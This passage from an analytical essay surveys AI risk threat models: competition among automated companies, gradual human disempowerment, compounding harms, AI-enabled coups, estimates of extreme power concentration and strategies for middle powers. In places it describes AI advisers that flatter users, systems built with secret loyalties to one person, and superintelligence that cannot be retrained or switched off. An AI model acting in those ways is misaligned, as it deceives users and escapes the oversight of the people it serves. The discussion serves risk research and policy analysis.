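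Critch varies the details of the scenario to show how little they matter. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Stopping the companies would mean civil war. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Likewise, closing or reforming one company would change very little.

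The weak point of the story is that the owners get so little out of it. A fully automated company can trade at full speed and still pay its shareholders, who could spend the money on protecting farmland. Nor would this cost them much of their position. Suppose companies reinvest 99 percent of their income on average, one reinvests only 95 percent, and growth is proportional to reinvestment. By the time the whole economy has grown ten-thousandfold, the more generous company still has

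10,000^(95/99 − 1) ≈ 69 percent

of its original share. On this view, a company whose AI let its owners starve would simply have a misaligned AI, and competition would not be the root of the problem.

Critch answers that the boards themselves would loosen control. Regular meetings with an automated chief executive slow a company down, so each board holds fewer of them, even though it wishes its competitors would stop cutting theirs. If each round of delegation loses 2 percent of what remains of the owners' intentions, only 36 percent is left after 50 rounds. Occasional corrections would prevent most of that loss. The disagreement therefore depends on how much speed a company gives up by checking its AI, and whether governments can make every company check. Two or three leading governments could conceivably agree on common rules, but with dozens, the booming low-regulation countries Critch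 describes become a much bigger problem.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and staff armies, which gives even a dictator some reason to look after the population. This second reason is easy to miss because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

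In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. If AI did most of the work, both shares could fall sharply unless governments redistributed far more than they do now. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might, like an oil state, find it easier to ignore its citizens because it wouldn't depend on their taxes. Culture would also lose a safeguard, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would no longer disappear with them if AIs kept spreading it.

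Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a government supports everyone who has lost their job, people keep their incomes but become dependent on the government just as it needs them less. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the money on lobbying and on persuading the public to welcome the change.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs. The relative kind could be hard to notice. Suppose people's total income grows 5 percent a year while the economy grows 20 percent. After 20 years people are 2.7 times richer, so most voters would probably judge the period a success, even though people's share of the economy has fallen to 7 percent of what it was.

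In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson disputes the economic argument. Wages may disappear, but people would still own the machines, and their AIs could invest the proceeds for them. If AIs earned money of their own, governments could tax it. A state could also give every citizen an investment fund and let them spend only the interest, so that they wouldn't rely on a new payment each year. Davidson agrees that most people could lose power to a small group of owners and officials. But he guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment has been solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

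In reply, Kulveit argues that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. British customs officers still collect money in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objects that kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. The history suggests that people with power notice when they are losing it and may fight to keep it.

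Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out strikes, political movements and other resistance that could slow or reverse the process. Fear of AI could also cause upheaval before the technology is able to, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline but weaker reasons to expect a good outcome, because resistance can fail or turn into civil war, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance and policing far more effective against protest.

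### Harms that make one another worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales considers a world where no actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has limitless ambitions. He argues that catastrophe is still plausible if three claims hold. The first is that AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, accidents and unemployment. The second is that these harms together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the total damage is large enough to be, or to cause, an existential catastrophe.

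Two harms can interact, as when disinformation spreads during an epidemic. Suppose infected people who follow health advice infect nobody, and those who don't each infect two others. If 60 percent follow the advice, each case leads to 0.8 new ones on average and the outbreak dies out. If disinformation reduces that share to 40 percent, each case leads to 1.2 and the outbreak grows. The disinformation might have done little damage without an outbreak, and a country that trusted its doctors might have contained the disease.

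Barak calls a similar combination a "hot mess", and guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, this is how it will happen. In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it. Fewer datacentres get built, so companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but limited attack, and the American government panics and keeps all new models from the public. Frontier AI continues in secret, for research and national security. China stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike. Each step is a fairly ordinary reaction to the one before, and together they turn a world where AI is spread among many actors back into a race between two sides.

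Bales leaves out AI's benefits because he wants to explore how things could go wrong, rather than estimate how likely that is. Like the harms, the benefits could interact. Cheaper medicine, faster detection of disease and better security would each make the other harms easier to contain. His argument gives governments a reason to prepare for several crises at once, but it doesn't show that the harms would outweigh the benefits.

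The three accounts would look quite different to someone living through them.

| Account | What drives it | What people would notice | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch's production web | Competition among automated companies | Cheap goods, then shortages of essentials | Common rules that slow the competition |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions that no longer need people | Rising wealth and declining influence | Secure ownership and political control |
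| Polycrisis | Separate harms that worsen one another | One emergency after another | Better defences and faster recovery |

In the first two scenarios, prosperity makes the danger hard to see, so an early warning could be very valuable. Everyone can see the trouble in a polycrisis, so a lack of money, trust or time to recover is more likely to be the problem than a lack of warning.

### Would truthful advisers give enough warning?

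If alignment works, leaders could ask superintelligent advisers where their policies were heading. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who control the leading governments and AI companies could then drift into losing everything. They would hear about the danger and have every reason to prevent it, and they could use AI to help them reach a deal. This argument is the best reply to the slow scenarios, especially Critch's.

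Davidson's view depends on people wanting honest advice. In his best case against it, he imagines that customers prefer AIs that flatter them, companies stop selling truthful ones because honest answers make the companies look bad, and governments choose systems that justify what they already want to do. He finds this case more convincing than he expected, but he still thinks employees who wanted the truth could probably get it.

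People might also rely too much on AI advisers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops questioning it. Testing before release can't show how far a user will trust the system's thousandth answer, though it may show that no single answer can do much harm. Deferring to an adviser isn't harmful in itself, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes in a study of how people use chatbots, but it becomes dangerous when the adviser is wrong and people have lost the ability to notice.

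Rivals may not cooperate even with perfect advice. Suppose a rule works only if every frontier actor accepts it, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them accept is 77 percent with five actors but only 8 percent with 50. Davidson's reassuring argument assumes a few dozen decision-makers. As AI spreads, the world moves closer to his more worrying scenario, which has about 20 frontier companies, several geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms adapting their models.

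Duettmann's deal-making AIs are meant to solve this problem, since each actor could promise to comply if enough others did. But to trust a foreign AI's promise, a country might need to inspect its code and training data, and the other country may fear that the inspector will pass on its secrets. A coalition of the strongest powers might instead be able to impose a rule on everyone else, but a coalition nobody could resist would be close to a single power.

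### When does the slide become a catastrophe?

The diffuse world stops being an intermediate scenario once people can no longer regain control, which could happen decades before they run short of food. Handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself mean people can't regain control, because they may still be able to take those decisions back. Davidson thinks well-aligned AI could make many decisions better than people do, and that refusing to delegate might be a serious mistake.

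A legal right to switch off AI systems may be of little use. A country whose farms, ports and power stations all run on AI might have enough food stored for six months, while its people would need 18 months to learn to run everything themselves. Parliament could still vote to switch the machines off, but the result would be famine. In Critch's story, the production web probably reaches this point soon after the last experienced workers retire, when life is still getting better and few people are worried.

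Diffusion could help here, because countries would automate at different speeds. If even a few kept enough farms and skilled workers, they could help others recover. But competition would push those countries to automate too, since it is expensive to maintain skills that machines have made unnecessary. They would need to treat the cost as insurance, as some countries do with reserves of grain and oil.

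A society can recover from a cyberattack, a recession and an epidemic, perhaps even in the same decade, as long as it recovers from each before the next arrives. If damage builds up faster than people can repair it, the decline might look temporary for a long time, because a polycrisis has no single decisive moment.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking what proportion of major company decisions AI makes and what proportion of popular culture it produces. Nobody knows what level of any of these would be dangerous. A country where AI made 40 percent of business decisions, including all those needed to keep the water running, might be less safe than one where AI made 90 percent but people could replace it within a month. Governments could learn more by testing how long their essential services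 would work with the AIs switched off.

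## Can power be concentrated while several states remain rivals?

Advanced AI could spread to many countries and still leave most people in them with little power. A balance between states depends on what each can do to the others, not on how many people control each state. The Soviet Union, for example, could deter the United States whether it was ruled by one man or a committee.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that rulers have so far needed people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall or leak, and workers can strike. Suppose a president's coup needs 20 commanders, each with an independent 80 percent chance of going along. The chance that all 20 go along is about 1 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, the chance rises to 33 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, but replacing them also leaves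 fewer people who could expose the plot.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from the research group Forethought, describes several ways a small group could use advanced AI to take power. A head of state could fill the army with AIs loyal to one person. A company's chief executive could build secret loyalties into systems that other people later use. Anyone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan propaganda, find weak points in a constitution, or hack military systems. The paper compares this danger to an AI takeover because superhuman AI seizes power in both cases, but in a coup it does so for the few people who control it.

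A small group might gain control of a state without a coup. In an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagines an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins. People are getting rich and don't object. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else hears and believes. A foreign government would still be dealing with the same state, with the same embassies and missiles.

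Power is already unequal, but much less so than in these scenarios. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. No country accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and the largest company accounts for less than 1 percent. Rivalry between states may have helped spread power in the past, because rulers who needed soldiers and taxpayers had reasons to bargain with them. If machines did the fighting and the work, a foreign threat would mostly give rulers an excuse for secrecy.

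### The 23 percent estimate

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an article from Forethought's newsletter, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment. Someone who thought superintelligence had an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and that developers had a 50 percent chance of solving alignment if it did, would put the chance of both happening and fewer than 25 people ending up in control at about 9 percent.

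Routes through a head of government account for more than half of the 23 points. In the two most likely, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8 points, which is fairly low because a company's own government can notice the company's growing power and step in. If the routes don't overlap, all the other routes account for about 15 points.

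The American government has shown that it can threaten a company. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon a warning shot.

It is less certain whether the government can see what companies are doing. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch on 29 September at which AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions.

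Suppose the government would stop four out of five company bids that could otherwise succeed. If weaker oversight reduced that to three out of five, twice as many bids would get through. That would raise the 8 points to 16 and the total to 31 percent, if nothing else changed.

The route through an autocracy depends more on the international race. China's released models trail America's by some months and China has far fewer chips, so it would probably need a stolen model, a better algorithm or a long American delay to overtake America. Any of these could happen over a century. The route through an alliance between a president and a company depends largely on whether military AI obeys the law or a particular person, and on whether courts and legislatures have AI as good as the president's.

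The numbers have wide ranges. They mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a route into steps makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but small errors in the steps multiply. A route with four steps, each with a 50 percent chance, has a 6 percent chance overall. That rises to 13 percent if each step has a 60 percent chance, and falls below 3 percent if each has a 40 percent chance. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented coup to within ten points, so 23 percent is mainly a way of saying that the danger is neither remote nor likely.

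The threshold of 25 is also somewhat arbitrary. If two rival rulers each had 15 powerful advisers instead of ten, the total would rise from 22 people to 32 and cross the threshold, but their subjects would hardly notice the difference.

### One small group or several?

Davidson and colleagues distinguish taking over a country from taking over the world, and suggest that the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI. The coup leader would still have to beat the other states, and most of the routes could end with control of one country.

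An autocracy that overtook the democracies would gain global control only if its lead became decisive. If its rivals kept nuclear forces that could survive an attack, it would be the strongest of several powers. An American president allied with an AI company could dominate the United States and still be unable to disarm China. If the United States and China each had an independent 30 percent chance of falling under the control of a small group, there would be a 9 percent chance that both did and a 42 percent chance that exactly one did. The chance that both did is probably higher than 9 percent, because a government that sees its rival centralise may copy it.

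Secret loyalties in AI systems could concentrate power even while states remain rivals. If a chief executive sold several rival armies AI that secretly obeyed him or her, those states might go on threatening one another while one person controlled all their weapons. Until that person gave an order, anyone counting states or missiles would wrongly conclude that power was divided.

A balance between small groups would have some advantages over rule by one group. People might be able to flee from one state to another, and no ruler could impose a mistake on the entire world. But it would add very little moral diversity. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that the best number of powerholders, considering only how their moral diversity affects the future, is about 10,000 to a million. More diversity allows people with different values to trade and probably helps them reflect, but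 it also makes conflict more likely. Two groups of ten people make only 20 powerholders, 500 times fewer than the lower figure. The estimate is also for powerholders who differ as much as randomly chosen people, and those who seize power may be more alike.

### How could countries without frontier AI protect themselves?

Most countries will not build frontier AI. Forethought has a plan for "middle powers", mainly liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence and imagines the United States producing 99 percent of world output. The middle powers' best chance is that America needs their help to stay ahead of China.

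The plan's first stage is for middle powers to keep as much economic and military strength as possible during the intelligence explosion. They should insist on buying frontier AI on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. In return, they could host secure datacentres, invest in AI companies, and support American foreign policy. They should also build factories, robots, batteries and other things that AI needs to be useful. Middle powers that have nuclear weapons should keep them. The plan doesn't recommend that middle powers try to build their own frontier AI.

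Access to American AI could be enough for other states to remain rivals if AI companies keep only a small share of the gains and most of the factories, expertise and customer relationships that complement AI are outside the United States. If AI companies keep 20 percent of the gains and 60 percent of these complementary resources are abroad, the foreign owners receive 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent of the gains. If AI companies keep 80 percent, the foreign share falls to 12 percent. Competition among several AI companies would help keep their share low, but a merged national project could set its own prices.

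If Washington refuses access, the middle powers' main threat is to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Carrying out this threat would hurt America only slowly, because it would keep the chips it already had. If American computing capacity would otherwise have doubled every seven months, an embargo that stopped all growth would leave it at about 30 percent of the expected level after a year. This serious loss may still come too late if superintelligence is only three months away. The plan therefore also suggests, at a much later stage, giving allies a way to destroy American datacentres if the United States breaks its promise.

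The second stage is a backup in which middle powers would demand a superintelligence that refuses to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, whoever gives the order. Americans could still become as rich as they liked, and other countries would have less reason to threaten their datacentres.

The guarantee binds the United States only if the country can't retrain the AI, switch it off, build a stronger one or bomb the computers it runs on. The United States would therefore have to hand military and political power to the AI permanently. Inspecting the AI's training wouldn't be enough, because other countries would need to know whether people and other AIs could ever overpower it. Forethought compares judging this to predicting who would win a civil war. It expects a gradual handover, with no clear moment when people lose the ability to take back control. It wants middle powers to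 press for safeguards now, while they still have leverage.

A guarantee to foreign countries that an AI will respect their borders wouldn't protect Americans, because the AI could still help a president ignore Congress. If it did, very few people would hold power in the strongest country, even though many states remained sovereign.

A Forethought author admits to being biased as a resident of Britain, but also gives impartial reasons to help middle powers. If the United States dominated the world and its democracy failed, the failure would be global. Allies that depend on America also have an interest in keeping it democratic and its AI market competitive. But more powers could mean more wars, a faster AI race and less control over biological weapons.

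### Four kinds of "sovereign AI"

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) has more modest aims. The London think tank considers dependence on American and Chinese technology unavoidable. It uses "sovereign AI" to mean more national control over how a country develops and uses AI, and it recommends four strategies.

| Strategy | Example | What the country gains | Main weakness |
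|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | The Netherlands, home of the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | A product that others can't do without | Technology may change, or foreigners may buy the company |
| Align | The United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in America's Stargate datacentre project | Early access to advanced models | Little protection if its patron's priorities change |
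| Share | The European Union | Joint funding and bargaining power | Members still rely on American cloud companies |
| Hedge | Japan | The ability to switch suppliers | High costs, and suspicion from several sides |

Britain's experience shows how a country can lose a specialism. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, and many people saw the price as a compliment to British AI. Chatham House now calls the sale a major strategic loss. A reader of Forethought's plan pointed out that DeepMind is still registered in Britain, so the government could take it over in an emergency. A takeover would not necessarily keep DeepMind's staff or give the government control of computers in other countries.

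Hedging is easier while companies publish strong open-weight models, since a government can keep running a model after its developer turns hostile. A country cut off in December 2026 could fall back on an open-weight model about three months behind the best public systems. This fallback would be much less useful if Chinese companies stopped publishing, or if a three-month lag came to mean a far larger difference in ability.

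Chatham House's strategies could keep useful options open during years of gradual progress, but none would stop a hostile superintelligence. Forethought's plan addresses that danger directly, but its strongest measures require governments to threaten their main ally over a technology that many leaders don't yet take seriously.

### Does a dependent state count as a pole?

The exit test for coalitions also applies here. A country that buys its AI from abroad is an independent power if it could still defend itself and keep its economy running after the supplier cut it off overnight. If its army and power grid would stop working, it remains independent only as long as the supplier allows.

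Many countries would fall between these cases. The Netherlands can damage an AI power by withholding chipmaking machines, but can't defend itself against one. France has its own nuclear weapons and could do extreme damage to any country that tried to conquer it, yet it might have to accept almost any commercial terms to keep its hospitals and factories running. Britain controls its nuclear warheads, but its submarines carry missiles from a pool it shares with the United States. Such leverage can get these countries a better deal without making them poles.

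A country must have its own advanced AI to count as one of the powers in a multipolar outcome, so renting it from a possible opponent isn't enough. A group of middle powers might qualify together if they had their own chips, a fairly recent model and a deterrent that didn't depend on foreign software.

### One world, three counts

In one hypothetical world in 2045, five states have nuclear forces that no AI can disable: the United States, China, Russia, France and India. Only an American national project and a Chinese one build frontier AI. France and India rent the American system, and Russia rents the Chinese one. The American AI accepts a change to its basic instructions only if the president and the project's chief executive both agree. China's leader alone controls the Chinese AI.

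This world is multipolar if we count its five armed states, bipolar if we count its two frontier developers, and an oligarchy if we count the three people with final authority over frontier AI. Adding the leaders who can launch Russian, French and Indian missiles brings the last count to only six.

The three counts can change separately.

| Change | Armed states | Frontier developers | People with final authority over frontier AI |
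|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| France and India give up their nuclear weapons for guaranteed access | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| An American company builds its own frontier AI under one person's control | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| The two national projects merge under their three controllers | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Congress must also approve changes to the American AI | 5 | 2 | 538 |

A general worried about nuclear war would care most about the first count. A French minister negotiating for access would look at the second, because two suppliers would give France an alternative. The last row might matter most to an American citizen, although a foreign intelligence agency that counted missiles and datacentres would see no change.

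On the strict definition, the original world has two full poles and three other states that can resist conquest but depend on foreign AI. It would also count towards nonplus's 23 percent if those three people really controlled the future. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* could count the same world towards its 25 percent for a multipolar outcome, because no nation has a decisive strategic advantage. Adding the two figures would therefore count some futures twice.
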